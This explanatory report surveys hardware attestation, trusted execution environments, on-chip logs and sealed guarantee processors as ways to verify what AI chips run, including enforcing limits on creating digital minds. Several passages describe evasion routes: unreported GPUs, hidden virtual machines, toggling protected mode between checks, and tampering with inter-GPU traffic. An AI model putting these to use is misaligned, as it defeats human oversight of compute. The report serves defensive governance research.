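# Verifying What Chips Run: Hardware Attestation, Proof of Computation and the Detection of Digital Minds

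## What would have to be certified

Compute verification means checking claims about what computer chips have run without trusting the people who operate them. The methods include signed reports from the chips, on-chip logs, rerunning a sample of the work, recording devices outside the chip, and comparing the computing a cluster could have done with the computing its owner reports. Engineers and policy researchers developed most of these methods for possible agreements on the training and deployment of AI. The methods might also help enforce limits on digital minds, which are computer systems, such as AIs or emulated brains, whose mental capacities would make them matter morally for their own sake. If a society or a treaty restricted the creation of such minds, a data center operator might have to support the claim that the chips declared at its site did not run a large population of them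 between January 1 and June 30.

"Declared" chips are those whose existence and location the checking party already knows. "Run" and "population" are harder to define. Bostrom and Shulman, two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tentatively claim in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one run, and that a mind's subjective time passes in proportion to the speed of the computation. If they are right, we cannot count minds by counting programs. One file copied onto ten thousand chips could be ten thousand minds, and a mind running at ten times normal speed would live through five years in those six months. So the certificate has to set an upper limit on how much mind-like computation took place, which an inventory of the software on the premises would not do.

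### Why anyone would ask for this

Nobody has settled whether any digital mind exists today. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields for *Futures with Digital Minds*, which defines digital minds slightly differently, as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 65% chance that they will exist by 2100 and a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030.

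Bostrom and Shulman conclude from this possibility that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. Their first reason is that someone could create a mind inside a computer and then imprison it, copy it against its will, torment it or kill it without anyone outside noticing. They compare this oversight to the services that protect children from abuse at home. They also argue that pirating software could amount to kidnapping if the software is a person, that dangerous AIs may need close monitoring, and that labor law would have to apply inside computers if most workers are there.

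Bostrom and Shulman propose that superintelligent digital minds should come into existence and thrive. They want limits on reproduction rather than a ban, because a firm or state that can mass-produce minds could swamp an election, bankrupt a welfare system, or create minds whose lives are bad. Even mild oversight of this kind requires a way to find out what a computer has been running.

In *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance*, the philosopher Bradford Saad, a co-author of the survey, argues for a stricter approach, which is to prevent the creation of digital minds for the time being. People currently have little moral concern for such minds, so creating them on a large scale would probably mean mistreating them on a large scale. Even well-meaning people do not know what a digital mind's interests would be. Saad adds that prevention is easier to design than a system of protections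 or rights, and that it avoids a conflict between keeping powerful AI under control and treating it decently.

All of these reasons could weaken, so Saad prefers provisional to permanent prevention and proposes that the regime include exit conditions. The candidates are of four kinds: the risks have dropped far enough; some technology has arrived, such as reliable ways of monitoring a system's welfare from its internals; experts have come to agree on which systems are minds and what is good for them; or society has built institutions able to protect digital minds. Saad does not choose among these.

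How much prevention a regime aims for also matters. In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban*, Saad points out that prevention comes in degrees, as it does with crime and disease, and that a local, temporary or imperfectly enforced ban could still do good. This makes verification easier, because a check that could miss a handful of concealed minds, but not a million, would achieve most of what such a policy needs. In *Three kinds of digital minds governance*, Saad also warns that penalties could push developers to hide the signs of a mind or move its creation out of sight. A ban that relied on self-reporting would be especially vulnerable to this.

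Some people support prevention for reasons other than AI welfare. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* quotes a principle in the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration that opposes designing AI systems "such that they deserve personhood". The likely motive is to stop companies from using an AI to avoid legal liability.

No agreement restricting digital minds exists. Of 29 experts interviewed between February and April 2026, including philosophers, legal scholars, consciousness researchers and policy professionals, almost all opposed legislating on digital minds at this stage. A few had mixed views and one was in favor. Opponents cited the scientific uncertainty, the risk of locking in a bad framework, and the damage that false alarms would do to a young field. The sample leaned toward people in AI safety in the United States and Britain, so it is weak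 evidence of opinion elsewhere.

The main reason to work on verification anyway is its long lead time. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a processor that checks how they are used. They expect that reaching a high standard of physical security and writing the protocols could take several years, so the work would have to start well before anyone needs the result.

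### Four questions

The prover is the party that operates the chips and makes claims about them, and the verifier is the party that checks those claims without trusting the prover. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) take both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. Their prover can be a company or a government, and their verifier can be a government body or a third party. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, plans for the worst case, in which the prover is a government colluding with all its domestic companies. The verifier is then a rival bloc of the same kind that hopes to use inspections to steal the prover's models and code. A workable check therefore has to convince the verifier while revealing very little to it.

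The claim about digital minds breaks into four questions:

- Accuracy: did the declared work really happen, in the way the prover declared it?
- Completeness: did anything else run on the same chips?
- Content: does the declared work contain minds?
- Hidden chips: does the prover have other chips that it never declared?

Baker and colleagues arrive at nearly the same list for AI treaties. They separate declared uses of computing from undeclared ones, because every use complies if all declared uses comply and there are no undeclared uses. Accuracy is their subgoal 1A, which a prover fails by reporting a weather simulation while running something else. Completeness is subgoal 2A, the search for undeclared work inside declared clusters. Finding hidden chips is subgoal 2B, which covers secret data centers and undeclared clusters inside known ones.

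Content is harder to verify for minds than for anything else verification researchers have considered. It falls under subgoal 1B of the scheme, which is to check that the declared work has the properties the rules require, given that the declarations are accurate. In an AI treaty, those properties might be that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, or scored below some mark on a test of dangerous abilities. A verifier with access to the model, data and code can measure such things. Baker and colleagues call writing technical rules that capture what policymakers care about an open problem, and leave it to others. The problem is much harder for minds, because there is no agreed test for whether a complete program with all its data is a mind. A verifier could know every operation that every chip performed and still be unable to say whether the claim is true.

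Baker and colleagues also observe that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a prover who wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely. The rule is approximate, since small violations in several places can add up to a large one. If the regime also had to certify whether a computation amounts to a mind, one of its subgoals would be something nobody knows how to test. Better hardware checks would still be useful. If the checks on accuracy, completeness and hidden chips are good, a prover who wants to run minds has to run them inside declared work, where others can at least examine them and argue about what they are.

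The second difference is scale. Baker and colleagues cover only large-scale computing, which they define as what thousands of high-end AI chips can do over several months. Their methods rely on sampling and approximation, so they could miss a small violation. That is acceptable for an AI treaty, because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing in one coordinated effort. A population of digital minds might not need coordination, and whether it would fall below the threshold depends on how much computing one mind needs.

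Most of the engineering is also still theoretical. Baker and colleagues judge that states could eventually become confident in verification, but that determined provers will probably be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip methods until research advances considerably.

### The cryptographic vocabulary

An example set over an imaginary week introduces a few terms that recur in every scheme. An operator has a hall of accelerators, chips built to do AI arithmetic quickly, usually graphics processors (GPUs). On Monday it starts a long training job. As the job runs, the program saves checkpoints, copies of its state from which anyone with the file could resume the run.

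The checkpoints contain the model itself, so the operator will not simply hand them over. Instead, it sends the verifier a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reproduce from different data. Once sent, each hash serves as a commitment. The verifier cannot read the checkpoint from it, but the operator can no longer pass off a different checkpoint as Monday's.

Each message also carries a digital signature, a tag that a device computes from the message and a secret key. The verifier can use the matching public key to confirm which device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature is not evidence that the message is true, because a chip with a stolen key or software designed to deceive can also sign a false report.

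To check a chip's current state, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip must include that number in its signed reply. A reply the operator recorded earlier would contain the wrong number.

On Friday the verifier picks some of the week's hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The operator feeds that data into a secure facility, which checks it and reports little more than pass or fail. Random selection keeps the number of checks small. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a prover who falsifies one record in a thousand. The formula does not depend on the total number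 of records, so 3,200 checks are enough for a million records or a trillion.

Cankaya finds this encouraging because a verifier needs to catch a state secretly breaking an agreement only once. The check therefore doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the state expects to lose more from being discovered than it would gain from cheating.

### Proving that nothing else ran

Random sampling can check only the runs an operator recorded, so the accuracy of the records is much easier to establish than their completeness.

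Suppose an accelerator can do at most 100 units of work an hour, or 2,400 a day. The operator declares one job of 1,800 units and commits to its checkpoints. The verifier re-runs a few stretches between checkpoints, and the results match. This is good evidence that the job ran, but the verifier would have the same evidence if the chip had spent the other six hours of the day running a digital mind. Checking the declared job more carefully would not show whether the chip used the remaining 600 units of capacity, or for what.

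To rule out the mind, the verifier must account for the chip's whole day. Petrie and colleagues describe how a prover could support such a negative claim by producing receipts for verified work until they add up to the chip's full capacity. In the example, that means 600 more units of receipts, or proof that the chip sat idle. The capacity figure must also be right. If the chip can actually do 110 units an hour, 240 units would be unaccounted for even if every receipt is genuine.

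The operator could also overstate the size of the declared job. Suppose the job needed only 1,500 units because the operator ran a more efficient version than the one it declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a realistic way this could happen. During training, chips often repeat operations to save memory, so they do more work than the job strictly requires. A cheating prover could skip the repeated operations and use the spare computation for something else.

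The same work on mechanisms offers a way to make some negative claims without receipts. If the connections between groups of chips are slow enough, the groups cannot work together on one large training run, whatever the operator declares or leaves out. This is useful for an AI treaty, but it works poorly for minds because it only rules out activities that need fast links among many chips. If one mind fits on a single chip, or on a few chips inside one group, a data center with slow connections could still run as many minds as its chips can hold, and the verifier would again have to account for every hour of every chip.

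## How a chip reports the software it has loaded

To account for how a chip spent its time, a verifier first needs to know what software it had loaded. In remote attestation, the chip signs a report on its state, and a verifier anywhere can check the signature. Cloud companies already use this technique to show customers that a rented server started the right software, so it is much closer to ready for use than most other verification methods.

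### From a secret key to a signed report

The procedure depends on a secret key that the manufacturer burns into each chip at the factory. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes such a key on the company's recent accelerators, where no software, firmware or host computer can read it. The chip typically uses this key to certify a separate attestation key, which signs the reports.

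A computer starts in stages, which Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, lists for a typical server. Code in read-only memory runs as soon as the power comes on and loads the firmware, which sets up memory and attached devices. The firmware loads the bootloader, which finds the operating system and starts its core, the kernel. Only then can an application run. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before running it, and the chip adds that hash (the "measurement") to a measurement register. Software cannot overwrite this register. It can only extend it, by the rule

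new value = hash(old value joined to new measurement)

and the register returns to zero only when the chip restarts.

In this example, a chip loads firmware, then a bootloader, then a kernel. Real hashes are 256 bits or longer, so the example uses a toy hash that writes the old register value and the new measurement side by side as a six-digit number, multiplies it by 7, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997.

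| Stage loaded | Its measurement | Number to hash | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (power on) | | | 000 |
| Firmware | 412 | 000412 | 890 |
| Bootloader | 187 | 890187 | 059 |
| Kernel | 650 | 059650 | 804 |

The register ends at 804. If the operator swaps in a doctored bootloader with the measurement 188, the register goes to 066 and then, after the same kernel, to 951. Loading the genuine kernel before the genuine bootloader gives 819. The operator cannot repair the record afterwards, because the chip hashed the doctored bootloader before running it. The operator could only load further software whose measurement happens to bring the register back to 804. This is easy with the toy hash, where a kernel measuring 629 would work, but nobody knows a feasible way to find such software with a real hash.

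Many chips also use secure boot, which blocks any boot stage that lacks an approved signature. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes GPUs that run only firmware signed by NVIDIA and whose hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. Secure boot keeps out unapproved software but leaves no record of which approved software ran. Enforcing a rule about digital minds requires that record, because manufacturers sign general-purpose firmware that can run almost any program.

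The verifier sends a nonce, and the chip returns a report containing the register value, details of the chip's hardware and firmware, and the nonce, all signed with the attestation key. The verifier checks the signature and then follows the certificate chain back to the manufacturer. The manufacturer certifies the chip's burned-in key, and that key certifies the attestation key. Without this chain, as Gloria Z points out, the verifier would know only that some key had signed a hash. The result can be trusted only if the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the chip's secrets.

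Companies do make the mistake of leaving out the nonce. The security firm Trail of Bits spent twelve weeks reviewing the system that runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One of the eight was that remote attestation did not guarantee freshness, so an old report could pass for a new one.

The last step is to compare the register value with a reference value, which is 804 in the example. NVIDIA publishes reference values for its own firmware and runs an online service that checks a GPU's report against them. A state that distrusts the United States would not want an American company to decide whether a report passes. NVIDIA also supplies a verification tool that runs locally, according to its *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, but the tool's users still have to rely on NVIDIA for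 the firmware's reference values. Reference values for software above the firmware have to come from whoever built it.

*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, adds two practical conditions. The verifier must be able to grant or withhold something depending on the result, because attestations that nobody reads do nothing for security. Failures must also be meaningful, but a bug in any device or connection in the machine can make attestation fail and uncompromised hardware look compromised. If one GPU in a thousand failed a daily check because of bugs, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce ten false alarms a day, and a cheating prover's failures could go unnoticed among them.

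### Protected environments

A report on what a machine loaded is less useful if the operator can change the contents of memory afterwards. Server operators normally can, because they control the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and manages the memory of each. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of the processor that the hardware isolates from the operator's own software. The hardware restricts which programs can access the protected memory, and most designs also encrypt data before it leaves the processor for the memory chips. The encryption keys stay in hardware registers that no software can read. An operator who inspects the encrypted memory sees only scrambled data, but can still see the pattern of memory accesses.

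Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a single process, called an enclave. Developers had to write software specially for it, and early versions offered little memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so ordinary programs run inside without changes. Cloud companies now sell these confidential virtual machines. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) relies on three properties of such a machine: the operator cannot read its memory, the hardware detects tampering with that memory, and the hardware signs a measurement of the software that the machine launched with.

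These properties hold only for versions without known flaws. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record a vulnerability in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's SEV-SNP in April. A report includes firmware versions because a verifier has to reject a previously accepted version once someone finds a vulnerability in it.

The secrecy also creates a problem for a regime on digital minds. A cloud company cannot see what a customer is running in a confidential machine it hosts, which makes a TEE close to an ideal place for the hidden abuse of minds that worried Bostrom and Shulman. The attestation report may be the only evidence about the contents that reaches the outside, so a regime that permits confidential computing would have to insist on receiving it.

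### Accelerators and models that span many of them

Large AI models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own processing cores and memory outside the main processor's control. NVIDIA extended confidential computing to them with its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and continued it with Blackwell (the B200 and B300). In the sequence Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, the owner first turns on the GPU's protected mode and resets it. The driver, running inside the confidential virtual machine, then sets up a shared encryption key with the GPU's firmware. Attestation comes next, and programs can run on the GPU only if it succeeds. Because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, the two usually exchange data through a "bounce buffer", a staging area in ordinary memory that holds only encrypted data.

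The verifier now has a report from the processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU about itself, and needs to know that they describe parts of the same computer. NVIDIA's online service checks both as a single bundle. Gloria Z describes another method, based on the published design of Tinfoil, a seller of private AI services. It puts the check inside the measured software. The processor measures a small boot program and its configuration file. The boot program runs first, collects the GPU's report, checks it against the configuration, and adds the result to the evidence that the processor signs. A verifier who has read the boot program's code can then infer from its hash that the check took place.

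Joining reports from separate devices fails if an operator can pass off one device's genuine report as another's. In a June 2026 conference talk on attestation for large systems, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) still counted this among the open problems. They gave relay and substitution attacks as the reason to bind separate components into one trusted unit, and also mentioned inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

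Binding becomes harder when a model is too big for one GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the NVLink connections between GPUs. The first software releases allowed only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) points out that someone with access to those links, or to the switches that join them, may be able to read or alter the data. Alteration should concern a treaty verifier most, because if the operator can change the numbers that one GPU sends to the next, all eight chips can report their software correctly and still carry out a different computation from the declared one.

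Blackwell GPUs encrypt their NVLink traffic, and up to eight of them can belong to one confidential virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight B200s. Protection slowed the serving of language models by about 1–3% when they had configured the software well, and by 30–40% when they had not. It slowed training by 10–13%. Most of the slowdown comes from communication. Each task that the host sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because the command is encrypted, and the GPUs must also encrypt whatever they send each other. The arithmetic runs at full speed. In NVIDIA's own tests on the B300, protection cut serving speed by 1–7.5%.

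A regime could therefore require protected mode for ordinary AI services at little economic cost. How much protected mode would slow a digital mind depends on how the mind uses the hardware. A mind that fits on one GPU would hardly slow down, while one that constantly exchanges signals among eight GPUs, as a large brain emulation might, would probably have a slowdown closer to that of training.

Many current systems are larger than eight GPUs. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 puts 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack, and NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across all of it. Nertney and Gilson say that getting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches to attest as one system is a separate challenge. Their talk also covered NVIDIA's method for confidential computing across several machines. If a mind or a model is spread over more hardware than one protected system can hold, a verifier has to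 collect a report from each part and check whether the parts that reported are the ones exchanging data.

### Private AI services

Several companies have built consumer products on attestation, and these are the best evidence that it can work outside a laboratory. In 2024 Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute, which used servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. In June 2026 it extended the service to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the components used there as NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. An Apple device will send data only to software that Apple has approved with a cryptographic signature. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, it bases attestation on at least two independent vendors, so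 an attacker would have to compromise more than one vendor to forge a report.

In WhatsApp's Private Processing, the user's phone checks the TEE's measurements against a third party's record while opening the encrypted connection, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own accelerators, launched with less verification. Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and planned to add further attestation later.

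With all three services, a matching hash may be of little use to someone who did not write the software. A phone can confirm that a server loaded the program with fingerprint 804, but this does not help the user if that program forwards every message to an advertiser. Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash becomes meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit or a publicly available program. Its example is a government that forces a cloud provider to install a compromised build. This situation would be ordinary under a treaty on digital minds, where the prover may be a government.

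Companies can give a hash meaning in three ways, which work best together. They can publish the code. They can make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the published source with the same tools gets an identical program and therefore the same hash. They can also enter every released version in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can edit retroactively. A log stops an operator from quietly using a special version for one customer or one week, though it does not ensure that anyone reads the software. When the security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries, it examined transparency proofs for the language model's instructions as well as the software images.

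Reproducible builds are the weak point in practice. Gloria Z notes that they are still uncommon because small build details often vary between machines, and that developers often have a trusted build service certify the result instead. flyingpenguin's critical blog post, *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, argues that without a reproducible build, nobody outside Apple can confirm that its published source matches what runs on its servers. Apple does promise to publish every binary, the compiled program that the hardware measures. Outsiders can analyze a binary, though this is far more laborious than reading source code. Published binaries might be enough for a treaty verifier with time and a staff of engineers.

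A larger difficulty is that these services work because the user holds something the operator wants. The phone doesn't send the message until it has verified the report. A company that rents out its model on someone else's servers can likewise withhold the model's decryption key until it receives a good report. But the operator of a data center full of digital minds may own the chips, the programs and the minds, and so need no key or data from anyone else. Such an operator attests only if a law or treaty requires it, and the verifier needs a penalty to impose when a report fails or never arrives.

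### What a passing report certifies

A valid report shows that one environment, on one genuine set of hardware, started with a particular collection of software. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. The report shows what the environment does afterwards only as far as someone can work that out by reading the code.

That inference can fail if a flaw in the kernel lets someone replace a program after the chip has measured it, or if the software reads settings that nobody included in the measurement. Gloria Z mentions feature flags, environment variables and startup options, any of which can change what measured code does. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that every unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. Meta fixed the problems that the auditors found. The usual remedy is to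 make the environment very small, with a kernel, one application and no way to log in or install anything else, so that there is less to measure and less that can go wrong.

Even if a chip measures its software perfectly, its report may not identify the model being run when that software is general-purpose. Suppose an operator runs a standard inference server, a program that loads a file of model weights and computes the model's responses to inputs. The operator publishes the source, anyone can rebuild it, and the hash matches. The server loads a translation model on Monday and, on Tuesday, a model that a panel of experts would unanimously call a digital mind. The two reports are identical except for their nonces, because the chip hashed the server program but not the weights, which the program reads later as data. An allowlist of approved programs would therefore accept both reports.

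The obvious improvement is to measure the weights too. The server hashes the weight file and extends a register with the result before it answers requests. Tuesday's register value now differs from Monday's, and the verifier can check it against a list of approved models. This helps a lot in enforcing many rules on AI, because those rules are often about particular models. But Gloria Z warns that two very different models can share one hash if the scheme does not fix the order of the values, or if it hashes them before the server converts them to another number format.

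A hash of the weights identifies a model but doesn't show how many copies are running or how fast. If experience grows with the number of runs, as Bostrom and Shulman suggest, a server handling two hundred conversations would involve far more experience than a server handling one, yet their attestation reports would be the same.

The hash does not cover the history that a system builds up as it runs. The weights alone may no longer fully describe an assistant with a long memory, and the weight file of an emulated brain would record only its initial state. An approved model that can write and run code, as many now can, might even start another program that nobody has measured. The hash also cannot settle the harder question of whether an approved model is itself a mind.

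The operator could narrow some of these gaps by adding rules to the measured software. Gloria Z suggests a server that records the computing resources each run uses and regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident log. If the server also counted active copies and refused to start more than a fixed number, its hash would support a claim about the number of copies as well as their identity. The verifier would then depend on an error-free review of the code, and inference software is large and changes constantly. Baker and colleagues also note that, even when the system software is verifiable, nobody has worked out a protocol for establishing which workload runs on it, and where its model and data sit in memory, if the prover is trying to disguise them.

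An operator can keep software out of a report by running it elsewhere on the same machine. The hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine with different software, and because the two are isolated, neither one's report covers the other. NVIDIA's current software allows several such machines on one server, each with its own GPU. Virtual machines do not share GPUs in NVIDIA's scheme, so the hidden one needs a GPU that is missing from the reports or one whose reported job has ended. A verifier with a list of every declared GPU's key could at least notice a missing one. Gloria Z estimates that if 1% of a site's 10,000 GPUs escaped the reports, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets its strict limit at that number of operations. If one digital mind needs one GPU, the same 1% could run a hundred of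 them all year round.

A GPU outside protected mode gives no useful evidence about its workload, and the owner controls whether that mode is on. Asad and Grunseid switched it on and off between their paired runs by changing a setting on the GPU and the type of virtual machine. An operator could do the same, running minds in normal mode from Monday to Thursday and rebooting into an approved configuration before a check on Friday. The nonce would prove that Friday's report was fresh, but the report would not cover the earlier days. The verifier could shorten the gaps by requesting reports at unpredictable times, or by requiring each environment to create a key at startup and keep signing with it, since a restart destroys the key. Neither measure helps if the operator never starts the chip in protected mode, because the chip then reports nothing. To change that, someone would have to compel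 owners to turn reporting on or build chips that report by default.

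## Logs and counters built into the chip

An attestation report describes how a chip started up. To enforce a limit on digital minds, a verifier also needs to know what the chip did in the months afterwards. Engineers have proposed chips that record their own activity by default, whether or not their owners want to report it. The record could hold samples of the chip's memory, signed statements about each job, or a count of operations.

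### Snapshots of a model's weights

The idea comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to police large training runs. A chip taking part in training holds a piece of the model's weights, which change with every step, so their values at any moment work as a fingerprint of the run. The proposed firmware would interrupt the chip at random times, copy the weights to the operator's own storage, and hash them. The times are random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand.

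The chip either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. If it uses the server, it cannot resume work until the server acknowledges the hash. Months later, the verifier can ask for the weights that match the hash and a transcript of the training that produced them (the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints). If the operator cannot produce these, it has to explain the run.

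Shavit doubts that remote reports alone would restrain a state that has physical possession of the chips, so inspectors would also examine a random sample. They would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. Suppose a fraction *q* of the chips are breaking the rules, each chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, and the violation lasts *T* days. In simplified form, the number of chips to inspect for a probability *p* of catching at least one is

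*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*(1 − e^(−*fT*)))

Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days, so a chip that breaks the rules for 30 days has a 95% chance of recording the violation. If 10,000 of an operator's 100,000 chips run digital minds for a month, inspecting 24 chips gives a 90% chance of finding one of them. If only 100 chips run minds, the same chance requires about 2,400 inspections. Both numbers rise roughly tenfold if the minds run for a single day. Sampling therefore suits a regime that can tolerate a few concealed minds but not a huge population.

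The scheme works only if chips reject unsigned firmware and manufacturers sign only firmware that keeps the log. NVIDIA's use of firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs is a partial precedent. The firmware also has to find the weights, which different programs store in different places. Shavit suggests logging the compiled program too, so that an inspector can later work out where the weights were.

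A harder problem is that accelerators also run climate models and other scientific work. Shavit knows of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these jobs from neural network training, and concludes that some chips would have to be exempt for now. The guarantee would then cover only the chips the operator lets the verifier monitor. This is a large gap for rules on digital minds, because an emulated brain might look much more like a scientific simulation than like language model training.

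### Signed certificates for each job

Baker and colleagues propose that the operator explain each job when loading it, rather than after the chip has recorded it, as with weight snapshots. The operator declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which memory locations and data packets will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The chip's system software, which secure boot keeps in place, compares this declaration with the code and data it observes. It then signs a workload certificate stating, for example, that a particular model was produced from particular code and data, or that a particular text was produced from a particular model and input. If the comparison is too complicated to do immediately, the software can sign a log of the data for the verifier to test later in a secure facility.

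The software has to monitor activity inside the cluster as well as what enters and leaves it, because an operator could encode forbidden weights in harmless-looking output.

Simpler versions of these certificates exist. Baker and colleagues mention an open-source one. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe work by the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys inside the processor and the GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a session key then signs any code or data loaded later. A server that switched from a translation model to a digital mind would therefore leave a record of the switch. But Petrie and Aarne point out that such a system only makes records harder to falsify. The operator can still run other software that signs nothing.

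Certificates for inference would be the most useful kind for detecting digital minds, because they would list the runs as well as the models. They would be weakest against a disguised workload. The software would look for expected patterns, such as the way chips combine their results at each training step, and nobody knows what pattern to expect from an arbitrary mind.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

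Baker and colleagues' certificates rely on software that runs on the same chip it is meant to check. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, instead does the checking on a separate, much simpler processor. An early outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), lists inputs this processor might receive: the accelerator's instructions, its performance counters or a trace of its activity, authenticated messages from other such processors, and the time from a clock protected against tampering.

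*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that places a processor between the accelerator and everything outside it. The processor can read, block or encrypt any data that passes through. The processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory are sealed in one enclosure. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secrets and blows many microscopic fuses, which permanently disables the accelerator. The design is open source so that rival governments can audit it, and new firmware needs signatures from an agreed number of parties.

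Petrie and Aarne call the checking device a guarantee processor and a component on the main data path an interlock. All data and instructions must pass through the interlock, so the verifier does not need to understand or trust the accelerator's internals. The guarantee processor can confirm the accelerator's arithmetic by redoing random portions of it. Ideally it would be fast enough to check one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic to other GPUs would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's, and encrypting its traffic toward the wider network about 0.5%.

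The version that outsiders could build soonest would replace or reprogram the network card, which carries traffic between servers. The card is a good place to monitor a training run spread over thousands of chips, but the internal activity of a mind that fits inside one server would never reach it. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its own memory and 900 with neighboring GPUs, but only 128 over the connection that leads to the network.

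The guarantee processor would then have to read the accelerator's memory directly. NVIDIA's hardware lets other devices do this, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might fake what the device reads. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode currently blocks such reads. Unless NVIDIA changes this, a regime would have to choose between that mode, which produces attestation reports, and a guarantee processor that can read the accelerator's memory.

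In its most detailed form, the log would describe every small program that the accelerator executes and the blocks of data it works on. As a rough estimate, Petrie and Aarne suppose ten such programs a second and a kilobyte to describe each. That is 10 kilobytes a second, or about 156 gigabytes per chip over six months, which fits on an ordinary drive. Logs become unwieldy when 100,000 chips work on one job and their logs have to be analyzed together, since the combined record grows by a gigabyte every second. Logs would be easier to handle for minds that each occupy one chip, because the verifier could analyze each chip's log separately.

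Petrie and Aarne also show how to count the operations behind a result without counting any twice. Each interlock keeps a list with a separate entry for every chip that could have influenced its data, attaches the list to whatever it sends, and keeps the higher figure for a chip when two lists disagree. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips only added up totals, the first would count 5,000 operations, but with the lists it counts the correct 3,000. A list covering a million chips takes up about 30 megabytes.

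Such a list would show an emulated brain spread over eight chips as one connected group, but it would show eight hundred separate agents that send each other messages the same way. The list therefore puts an upper bound on the size of any single system, but it doesn't show how many minds the system contains.

### Three places to put the counter

Any of these logs could use a trustworthy count of operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three ways to get one. The cheapest is to use the chip's existing counters, which on the H100 cover arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic over its connections. These counters were built for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest choice against an operator determined to cheat. They might be enough for domestic rules on cooperative cloud companies.

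A single guarantee processor is easier to protect, because designers can put all their effort into hardening one enclosure, but it is also a single point of failure. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic has to pass through such a device. Petrie and Aarne's percentages cover only the encryption.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block controls some small but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and holds a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random nonce, and whoever authorizes use of the chip signs a license for that nonce. A valid license raises the allowance, every operation lowers it by one, and at zero the block stops working. To use the chip without permission,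 an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control.

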